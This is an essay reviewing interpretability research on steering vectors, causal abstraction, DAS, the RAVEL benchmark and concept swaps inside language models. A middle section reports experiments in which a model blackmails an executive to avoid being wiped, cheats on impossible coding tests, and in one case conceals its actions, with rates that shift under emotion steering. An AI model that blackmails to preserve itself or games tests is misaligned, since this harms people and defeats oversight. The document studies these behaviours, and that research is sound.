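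A single feature was often enough to flip the concept, though for some concepts it often wasn't. Side effects on other concepts were rare, even though grammatical concepts overlap inside the model. For instance, singular and masculine shared about 41% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 14% for all pairs of concepts.

Efficacy and selectivity have to be read together, because an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity. Suppose an edit flips the target concept in 60 of 100 translations and changes another concept in 10, all of them among the 60. Efficacy is 60% and selectivity is 90%, but one in six successful flips has a side effect, so only 50 translations change as predicted. The joint success rate, here 50%, would show this directly.

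Whether success in several languages makes a separate-parts explanation less likely depends on the words tested. A feature could contain separate pushes towards "are", "sont" and "sind", the plural forms of "to be" in English, French and German. The context would suppress the words from the wrong languages, so the edit would appear to control one shared concept. Separate pushes would be much harder to arrange for ordinary nouns and verbs, because there are thousands of them and the right form depends on the sentence. Flips on unfamiliar vocabulary are therefore better evidence for a shared plural than flips on a handful of pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Brinkmann and colleagues also show successful examples from more natural sentences, but these are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

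The evidence is also weaker because the researchers had to tune the edit's strength for each concept and language, even though its direction stayed fixed across languages. They often set the strength far above any value the feature normally takes, and some edits produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the probes also had little effect on what the model wrote. On balance, the results make shared grammatical features likely in these models, but they don't show that one unchanged edit works in every language.

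### From answers to behaviours

Measuring a whole behaviour instead of an answer makes the test broader and the predictions vaguer. Results for the same behaviour can also depend on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama-2 models. They first compared the probabilities of two multiple-choice answers, then let the models write freely and had a panel of AI judges score the text from 0 to 10.

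| Behaviour | Change in multiple choice (log-odds) | Change in free text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.1 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.1 |

Only the hallucination direction clearly worked on both measures. Steering strengths differed between the two tests, so the effect sizes are not comparable. Still, a direction that produced a large gain in multiple choice and none in free text probably does not control refusal in general.

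*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, studies one set of directions across different behaviours. The researchers built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over these stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional humans, which the model produces through these representations. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

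None of the stories was about choosing between tasks, so the model's preferences are a held-out test of the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. They then steered with emotion vectors on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point rise would take an activity from winning half its comparisons to winning about 77%.

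They repeated this with 35 emotions. Before steering, they measured the correlation between each vector's activation on the activities and the activities' scores. These correlations predicted the effects of steering with the same vectors very well (r = 0.85). Testing 35 graded predictions is more demanding than checking whether one vector raises a score, but the predictions are not independent. If all 35 vectors contain some amount of a single good-or-bad component, that component could explain the whole pattern without any separate concept of bliss or hostility.

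The other tests involve misbehaviour. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it is asked to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass, and it can either admit this or cheat. Steering strengths are fractions of the typical length of an activation.

| Readout | Vector | Range of strengths | Rate |
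|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0% to 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | +0.05 to −0.05 | 0% to 66% |
| Cheating on code | Desperate | −0.1 to +0.1 | about 5% to 70% |
| Cheating on code | Calm | +0.1 to −0.1 | about 10% to 65% |

These effects are large and match how one would expect a desperate or a calm person to behave. The same two vectors changed the model's behaviour in two very different tasks, and neither vector came from stories selected for blackmail or cheating. Adding the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The preference tests used a steering strength of 0.5, five to ten times the strength used in the tests of misbehaviour.

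### What would count as a coherent behaviour?

If researchers replace the concept of France with China inside a model, they know in advance that the capital should become Beijing. Nobody has comparable predictions for desperation. It might make an assistant more sycophantic, because it needs the user's approval, or less, because it has no patience for politeness. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, the "desperate" vector had mixed effects on sycophancy depending on the strength, and either an increase or a decrease would have been easy to explain afterwards.

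Blackmail became more common as the researchers increased the strength of the "angry" vector to about 0.025, and then less common as they increased it further. At high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. This explanation for the drop is plausible, and the transcripts support it. But if anger can predict both more blackmail and less, the blackmail rate on its own is a poor test of whether the vector represents anger.

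Predicting only that a rate will rise is also a weak test, because most behaviours have many causes. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, while subtracting the "nervous" vector increased it, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Generally disrupting the model's planning might also reduce blackmail, without involving emotion.

Committing to predictions before the experiment would help, especially predictions that distinguish easily confused emotions. For example, anger and desperation might both increase harshness, while only desperation should increase cheating on an impossible test. Scoring how the model carries out a behaviour also helps, since the angry disclosure to the whole company was a more specific sign of anger than the change in the blackmail rate.

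### Emotions or situations?

Even if every prediction were correct, the label could still be in doubt. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. Stories about desperate characters are usually about people running out of options, so a vector from these stories might represent "few options left". Steering with it would then lead to blackmail and cheating because people with few options often take extreme measures in the text the model learned from.

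Peiris draws much of the evidence from Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while those for negative emotions made them less common. In another, activation of the "desperate" vector rose before the model cheated and fell once it found a shortcut. Peiris sees a tension between these results because negative emotion seems to reduce one kind of misbehaviour but precede another.

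The tension is not very strong. Paranoia and desperation are both unpleasant, but they need not have the same effect on someone's caution. The blackmail results had already shown that pleasantness alone doesn't determine what the model does. Peiris replies that assigning a different emotion to each behaviour makes the hypothesis hard to falsify, which is a fair objection unless researchers make the assignments in advance.

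Peiris also compares how steering changed the model's choices with how it changed the tone of its writing. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more on code, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also made it cheat more, and filled the text with capital letters and interrupted sentences. If the "desperate" vector represented desperation, one might expect both the choice and the tone to change. In the blackmail scenario, however, steering towards "desperate" did make the model's reasoning frantic. This mixed result counts somewhat against the emotional reading, but favours the situational one only slightly.

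Peiris proposes to run the emotion probes on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features. If the features for concealment were active but the emotion probes showed no change, the emotion vectors would be missing something important about misbehaviour, which would matter a great deal for monitoring. But this would be little evidence about whether the "desperate" vector represents desperation, since concealment could have other causes.

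A more direct test would use stories in which the character's emotion doesn't match the situation, such as a calm character who has run out of options and a desperate one who has plenty. Researchers could build one direction from the emotion and another from the situation, then see which of them changes the rate of cheating. So far, the emotion reading and the situation reading both predict most of what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

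### Judging harm and refusing

Language models tend to refuse requests that they judge harmful, so a direction that changes how often a model refuses could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the instruction.

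If refusals had been the only readout, the two directions could easily have been mistaken for one concept. The judgement of harm distinguished them, because a direction for harm should change that judgement and a direction for refusal should not.

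## Causal abstraction: one variable that must answer for every output

A harmfulness direction should change a model's judgement of a request, while a refusal direction should not. This prediction assumes that the model judges the request first and refuses because of that judgement. *Causal abstraction* makes such assumptions explicit. Researchers write down a small causal model of how they think the network works, then check whether the network responds to edits as the causal model does.

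A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. To intervene on a variable, we set it by hand and recompute everything that depends on it. Suppose a model's input is a city, its one internal variable is the city's country, and three rules compute the capital, language and continent from the country. For Lyon, the country is France and the answers are Paris, French and Europe. If we set the country to Japan and leave the input as Lyon, the answers become Tokyo, Japanese and Asia.

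A rival causal model could look up the capital, language and continent directly from the city. Both models give the same answers for every city, so we can distinguish them only by intervening on the country.

To compare a network with a causal model, researchers need an *alignment*, which assigns each variable to some part of the network and translates that part's activations into values of the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the requirement roughly as follows. Let L be the network, H the causal model, x an input, i an intervention on the network, and τ the translation. Then

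τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the causal model. This must hold for every output, so changing the part of the network we align with "country" must produce the right capital, language and continent.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers test an alignment with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches whose outcome the causal model predicts. Suppose they have aligned "country" with some part of the activation at the city's name.

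1. They run the network on a source prompt, such as "Osaka is a large city", and save that part of the activation.
2. They run the network on a base prompt that asks for the capital of the country Lyon is in, and overwrite the same part with the saved values.
3. They make the same change in the causal model, setting the country to its value for Osaka. The causal model gives "Tokyo".
4. They check whether the network also gives "Tokyo".

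*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these tests in which the two agree. For N pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = causal model's answer after the swap],

where 1[…] is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. In the invented results below, a cross marks an answer that differs from the causal model's prediction.

| Base → source | Capital | Language | Continent | All three correct |
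|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon → Osaka | Tokyo | Japanese | Asia | yes |
| Lyon → Munich | Berlin | French ✗ | Europe | no |
| Osaka → Lyon | Paris | French | Europe | yes |
| Osaka → Busan | Tokyo ✗ | Korean | Asia | no |
| Munich → Busan | Seoul | Korean | Europe ✗ | no |
| IIA | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The joint figure matters more here, for the same reason joint success did earlier. The 80% for continent also overstates the edit's success. Lyon and Munich are both in Europe, and Osaka and Busan are both in Asia, so an edit that did nothing would get those two swaps right. Of the three swaps that should change the continent, only two did.

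Joint scoring can reverse a conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits to the language information in a model's activations, some of which seemed to make the model better at maths problems in several languages. The gains were concentrated in cases where the model had stopped answering in the language of the question. When an answer had to be both correct and in the right language, the most accurate edit produced fewer successes than no edit.

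### Learning a rotation

A network may contain the right variable without storing it in any particular neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This works for all four inputs, since the sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 otherwise.

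Suppose the causal model has one variable for each input, and we align the first variable with h₁. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting the first variable to 1 should make the output "true". But swapping in the source's h₁ changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". The alignment fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden activations by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

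Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2, learns such a rotation. After rotating the activations, it treats the first k coordinates as the variable and swaps only those. If P is the projection onto the corresponding subspace, the edited activation is

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b),

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after a swap match the causal model's, while the network itself stays frozen. Researchers have to choose k in advance, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the subspace too.

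Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural causal model checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a small trained network, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. An alternative causal model that stores only the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These accuracies were measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are weak evidence about new cases. The gap between the causal models is still informative because DAS had the same freedom to fit each one.

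### Why a shared alignment is harder to fit

DAS optimises an edit to produce particular outputs, which can succeed for the wrong reasons, as it did with the MLP in GPT-2. Requiring one alignment to work for several outputs makes accidental success less likely. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional activation means choosing k(n − k) numbers, which is 4,095 when n = 4,096 and k = 1. If researchers learn a separate subspace for each of three outputs, each set of 4,095 numbers has to satisfy one condition per pair of cities, whereas a single set shared by all three outputs has to satisfy three conditions per pair.

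The linear model shows what a shared direction rules out. A swap along a single unit vector v shifts readout i by

(w_i·v)(v·(h_s − h_b)).

Only the second factor depends on the pair of cities, so the three readouts must shift in the same ratio for every pair. If a swap from Lyon to Osaka shifts capital, language and continent equally, then a swap from Lyon to Munich cannot shift capital and language but leave continent unchanged, whereas three separate directions would allow both results.

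A real country variable would need more than one dimension, because it has to distinguish nearly 200 countries. But a larger subspace may have room for separate parts that encode the capital, the language and the continent. Requiring all outputs to share one alignment is therefore a strict test only when the subspace is small, or when researchers learn the alignment from some outputs and test it on others.

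Geiger and colleagues found a bundle of this sort in BERT. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the task was to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. Using DAS, they found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails the other. But a second rotation, learned inside that subspace, split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore held the two words, and the network still had to compute how they were related. In the hierarchical equality network, the same test gave an IIA of only 51%, so that subspace did seem to hold the relation itself.

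### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. It contains questions about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of 3,552 cities, the questions cover the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find a feature for each attribute, usually a subspace of the activation at the last token of the entity's name.

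Suppose a method proposes a feature for the continent. The experimenters take its value from a prompt about Tokyo and insert it into prompts about Paris. When they ask for the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia, and when they ask for the language, it should still be French. RAVEL turns this into three scores:

- *Cause* is the share of tests in which the target attribute takes the source's value.
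- *Iso* is the share in which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- *Disentangle* is (Cause + Iso)/2.

The table gives Disentangle scores for some of the methods on Llama 2 7B, averaged over attributes and kinds of entity.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
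| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS trains only on changing the target attribute, while the multi-task version also trains on leaving the other attributes unchanged. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compared DAS with a new method on RAVEL, and DAS did better for every model and variable tested, though the new method needs no causal model or curated pairs of prompts.

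The scores are less impressive than they look, because an edit that did nothing would score near zero on Cause and near 100% on Iso, giving a Disentangle score of about 50%. Because Disentangle averages the two, it also doesn't measure how often one edit changed the target and preserved everything else.

### Should the continent change?

When researchers edit a city's country, RAVEL counts a change of continent as a fault. Anthropic's replacement of France with China counted the same change as a success. Both can be right, because they assume different causal models:

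| Edit to Paris, with values from Tokyo | Attributes looked up separately | Other attributes follow from country |
|---|---|---|
| Edit country, ask for continent | Europe | Asia |
| Edit country, ask for language | French | Japanese |
| Edit continent, ask for country | France | France |
| Edit country, ask for latitude | 49° north | 49° north |

Huang and colleagues note that a country entails a continent but not the reverse, and contrast RAVEL with benchmarks that test whether such consequences follow from an edit. RAVEL tests whether researchers can separate two attributes, which is reasonable, but its Iso score isn't a neutral measure of whether an edit found the variable for the country. To test the country-first model, researchers would have to count Asia and Japanese as correct after a country edit, and still require the latitude to stay the same.

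The latitude question shows whether an edit replaced only the country or the whole city. If researchers replaced the entire activation for Paris with the activation for Tokyo, the country, language and continent would all change as the country-first model predicts, but the latitude would change too.

In Llama 2, editing the feature that ordinary DAS found for any attribute of a city also tended to change the continent and the time zone. For example, editing the continent feature changed the time zone in 62% of tests. Under the country-first causal model, the continent should change after an edit to the country but not after an edit to the language or latitude. These results therefore suggest that the features contained more than their labels implied, which nothing in the training discouraged.

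Multi-task DAS mostly separated the continent from the other attributes. This is only weak evidence against the country-first model, because an optimiser with more than a hundred dimensions to use might change the country while cancelling the effect on the continent. Similarly, an edit fitted to two readouts can raise one and lower the other.

The optimiser's failures are more informative. Multi-task DAS could not isolate the country from the language even though it was trained to separate them, and the same pair was hard to separate for all five supervised methods. We would expect this if both answers depend on one variable. However, latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate, and neither determines the other. Their answers are numbers of the same kind, so something about the answer format may have caused the difficulty. The country and language result therefore suggests a shared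 country variable, but to make a case for one, researchers would need to rule out a similar explanation for that pair.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

So far, the translation between network and causal model has been a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers allow any invertible map, they can align any algorithm for a task with practically any network that solves it.

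The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs (as with text), that different inputs always give different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm. After a swap, the transformed activation combines some coordinates from the source with the rest from the base. No ordinary input needs to produce that combination, so the map can send it to any activation that gives the answer the algorithm calls for. Such a map always exists under these assumptions, but it may be a gigantic lookup table.

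Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps could be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks trained in the same way as the rotations in DAS. On hierarchical equality, rotations had worked much less well in the network's third layer than in its first, and this difference had seemed to show where the network held each variable. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. It was above 80% even for a network with random weights.

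Sutter and colleagues found the same with language models on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. They tried to align it with four Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, so the match between those models and the algorithm must have come from the map.

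A further experiment used networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues had chosen themselves. The formulas

(A and B) or (B and C)

and

B and (A or C)

always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate steps. When a network had been trained to use the steps of the first formula, rotations gave an IIA of about 100% for that formula and 75% for the other. For a network trained on the second formula, the figures were about 100% and 65%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished in both cases. This is the most damaging result for unrestricted maps, because the right answer was known and the more powerful method could no longer find it.

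On hierarchical equality, non-linear maps stayed near chance for the algorithm that stores only the first object. A map could reach 99% on 1,000 training examples but not on 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to memorise that many. So although the theorem guarantees that a map exists, some false alignments are still hard to learn in practice.

Testing several outputs does not necessarily solve the problem. If the question comes before the edited activation, that activation can contain information about the question, so an unrestricted map can make a different edit for each question. If the question comes after the city's name, one edited activation has to serve every question, which is harder. There may be no activation that leads to Tokyo, French and Africa, but the activation for Osaka certainly leads to Tokyo, Japanese and Asia. An unrestricted map could therefore match the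 country-first model by substituting the whole Osaka activation, unless researchers also test attributes that should stay the same.

### Limits on the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which are convenient and also fit how later layers process the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information along a direction, whereas a complicated map might extract information that no later layer could use. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences does have such representations.

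The results on Pythia also support the restriction. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their IIA rose during training along with the model's accuracy on the task. Large enough non-linear maps were almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute part of the solution.

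Geiger and colleagues had already seen a version of this in 2023 when they applied DAS to untrained networks. IIA did not exceed chance in small networks, but it rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input. A bigger random network contains more accidental structure that a rotation can exploit. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions also has room for such structure, so requiring a linear map is not enough to guard against it without a control on an untrained model.

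Another way to limit the possibilities is to restrict the causal models. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking them from established linguistic theory, such as rules for how the vowels in a word must match. This keeps researchers from inventing an algorithm to suit their data, but a flexible map could still match an untrained network to an algorithm drawn from theory.

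### New inputs and new outputs

The best reply seems to be Sutter and colleagues' own follow-up. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, however complex the map. For the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

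The likely explanation is that the map for the untrained model had memorised how to produce each name, while the trained model has a signal for the order of the names that doesn't depend on which names they are. Changing the names changed both the inputs and the possible answers, so it also tested the alignment on held-out readouts. For a country variable, researchers could learn an alignment from questions about the capitals and languages of some countries, then test it on questions about the continents and currencies of others.

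A successful alignment should also help predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal features to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. Several methods worked well on familiar kinds of input, but on unfamiliar ones, features with a causal role in the model's answers were better predictors than features chosen without regard to causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss an example in which the model must say whether a price lies between two others, and the new prompts give the prices in a different currency. If the model still sets the variables of its usual algorithm correctly, its answer is likely to be right.

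### What the variable represents

If every network implements every algorithm, every network might also seem to represent everything. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this problem seriously because they hold that an internal state gets much of its content from its causal role. In the hierarchical equality model, one variable represents "these two faces have the same expression" because it depends on the two faces and the final answer depends on it. An unrestricted map could give almost any network a state with that role.

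They respond by accepting the broad sense of "implements" but denying that every implementation is explanatory. An alignment with a bizarre map still tells researchers how to control the network's output, which they think deserves a name. A good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new situations, and this depends on whether the system itself uses the variables. For example, a child might be able to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, it should still work when the faces are replaced with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the variable at best represents sameness within a limited domain.

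The broad sense of implementation is too weak to support claims about internal concepts, because an unrestricted map may itself do the computation. A simple map that achieves high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new inputs and new kinds of question is much better evidence.

The choice of causal model also determines what counts as an error. Suppose a network treats the Austrian city of Graz as German. We could say that its country variable is wrong for Graz, or we could write a causal model with a special rule for Graz, which would fit the network perfectly and leave no error. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simpler causal model that fits slightly less well.

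Several outputs can help to justify that preference. If the network wrongly gives Berlin as the capital, .de as the internet domain and +49 as the dialling code, a single wrong country explains all three mistakes, while a model with separate lookups needs three exceptions. An interchange intervention with Vienna's country as the source could then test the single-country explanation, which predicts that one edit will correct all three answers.

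## Swapping one concept and asking many questions about it

If Claude looks up several facts through a single country variable, one edit to that variable should change all of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by replacing France with China. They derived their vectors for "France" and "China" from general text, without training them on questions about capitals or currencies, so every answer they measured was a held-out test of the edit.

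### The Jacobian lens

The method behind these vectors is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It looks for directions that make the model more likely to say a given word, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the residual stream at the end of the model. For layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

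J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The average, E, runs over all such pairs of positions in a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, taken from text like the model's training data. Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The row for "China" is the J-lens vector for "China" at that layer.

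Derivatives computed on a single prompt reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word and effects specific to that prompt. Averaging the derivatives over many passages is meant to leave only the general tendency. By contrast, averaging activations over texts about China would pick up anything that tends to occur alongside China.

Researchers can also use the lens to read an activation h. The formula

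softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where "norm" is the model's own rescaling before the unembedding, gives a score for every token. The logit lens that Nadaf used is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in what Claude wrote.

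A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can usually combine to form any activation. But only about 25 of them are active above chance at a typical position. The researchers define the *J-space* as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can form with non-negative weights. The part of an activation in the J-space never explains more than a tenth of the variance, and its contents only become meaningful about a third of the way through the model. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain consciousness, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

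### A swap in numbers

To illustrate the earlier formula for exchanging two coordinates, let the vector for France be v_F = (1, 0, 0), the vector for China be v_C = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation be h = (2.3, 0.4, 4).

1. Write h as 2v_F + 0.5v_C + (0, 0, 4). It contains 2 units of France, 0.5 units of China, and a remainder that involves neither.
2. Exchange the two amounts, which gives 0.5v_F + 2v_C = (1.7, 1.6, 0).
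3. Add the remainder back. The new activation is (1.7, 1.6, 4).

Gurnee and colleagues make the exchange at every token position and across a band of middle layers. If c_F and c_C are the original amounts of France and China, the change to the activation is

h_new − h = (c_F − c_C)(v_C − v_F).

The size of the edit therefore depends on how much more France than China the activation contains. If the lens detects almost no France in it, the swap changes almost nothing.

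The researchers also tried a "double strength" swap, which makes this change twice as large. In the example, it would leave −1 units of France and 3.5 units of China. That is no longer an exchange, and ordinary inputs may well never produce such a state.

### Sixteen questions

To test whether one vector can serve many uses, the researchers chose four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words) and wrote four questions for each kind. They used four concepts of each kind, which gives 12 ordered swaps per kind, such as France to China or China to France. Testing every swap on each of the 16 questions made 192 trials. A trial succeeded if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top prediction.

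| Kind of concept | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 48 | 42 |
| Months and animals | 96 | 34 |
| Number words | 48 | 0 |
| All | 192 | 76 |

Months did better than animals. At double strength, the total rose from 76 to 101.

These figures count successes per trial, so they don't measure how often one swap changed all four answers. For countries, the six failures could fall on six different swaps, leaving 6 of the 12 fully successful, or on only two, leaving 10. The joint success rate is therefore between 50% and 83%. If the failures were independent, we would expect about 7 fully successful swaps. Even 50% is impressive for an edit that nobody had trained on the questions, but only a rate near 83% would show failures concentrated in a few swaps, as a shared variable predicts.

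Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, draws a stronger conclusion from the swap of France for China, which also changed the currency to the yuan. It argues that if each type of question had its own copy of the country, a single edit could have changed at most one answer. Since all four answers changed, it concludes that all four types of question must use one shared representation.

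Consistent answers after a swap don't prove that the model uses one shared concept, because the way the researchers compute the vectors could combine separate copies. For example, a model could have four coordinates: France for capital questions, France for language questions, China for capital questions, and China for language questions. Suppose it says "China" because of the third coordinate in half of the passages and because of the fourth in the other half. The derivatives in the two cases are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and their average is (0, 0, ½, ½). By the same reasoning, the vector for France is (½, ½, 0, 0). A swap then turns the activation (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 1), so both answers change to match China even though each depends on a separate coordinate.

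I don't think separate copies of the concept are very likely, since a model would have to learn each one, but the swap alone can't rule them out. We could check by computing the lens from passages that involve only one kind of use and seeing whether the resulting vectors still work for the others. This would take little compute, because a lens computed from only ten passages did better than the older lenses in the researchers' tests.

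Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment, and their three reviews appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one review, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise the related concern that the J-lens selects vectors for their influence on what the model says, so we should expect it to find vectors with large effects inside the model. Those vectors could still work through quite different mechanisms. Butlin and his co-authors accept that certain representations in Claude are unusually accessible to other computations, but think it is still open whether these form one unified system.

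### Why number words failed

The swaps tended to fail when the lens had barely detected the original concept. Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each concept's vector and the unedited activations. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest, in line with their success rates. After most failed swaps, the model still gave the original answer, but the new answer had often moved up the ranking.

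The formula for the size of the edit explains much of this. If the activations have only a small component along the vector for "three", swapping it for "five" changes them very little. The 48 failures with number words are therefore weak evidence against a shared number concept, because the swaps may never have touched one. The researchers suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in the J-space's role but along directions that the vectors for number words don't match.

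The mismatch explanation is plausible in general, because the lens has one vector per token and concepts don't correspond one-to-one with tokens. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have a vector, while a concept that takes several tokens to write has none. The researchers built the *template lens*, which instead derives a vector for a whole word from passages that lead up to it. With this lens, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the first token of each name did not. Across 112 pairs, J-lens swaps worked much less often when the concept was several tokens long, while template-lens swaps still worked. Some failures therefore come from a poor vector rather than a missing concept.

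Swapping numbers does sometimes change the answer. Given "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 21 and 42 for other numbers changed the result, but swapping the 4 or the 17, which appear in the prompt, had essentially no effect. The number words in the sixteen questions also appeared in the prompt. Perhaps Claude represents a number in the J-space mainly when it has computed the number itself and must use it in another step, though one arithmetic problem is weak evidence for this.

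### Does the vector already contain the answer?

The separate-parts explanation would also be right if the vector for China contained some "Beijing", some "yuan" and some "Asia". The averaging doesn't rule this out, because texts that mention Beijing often go on to mention China. A push towards Beijing may therefore raise the later probability of "China" and end up in the China vector.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for hidden intermediate answers with two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out an unstated fact before it can answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must first identify the spider. When they replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran similar swaps on 50 prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer matched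 the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained a bit of "6", then swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the model as swapping 8 for 6 directly. In Sonnet 4.5, the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, at the median of the successful trials. This is good evidence that the model uses the animal before it has the answer. But the comparison covered two-hop questions, so it supports the sixteen-question test only indirectly.

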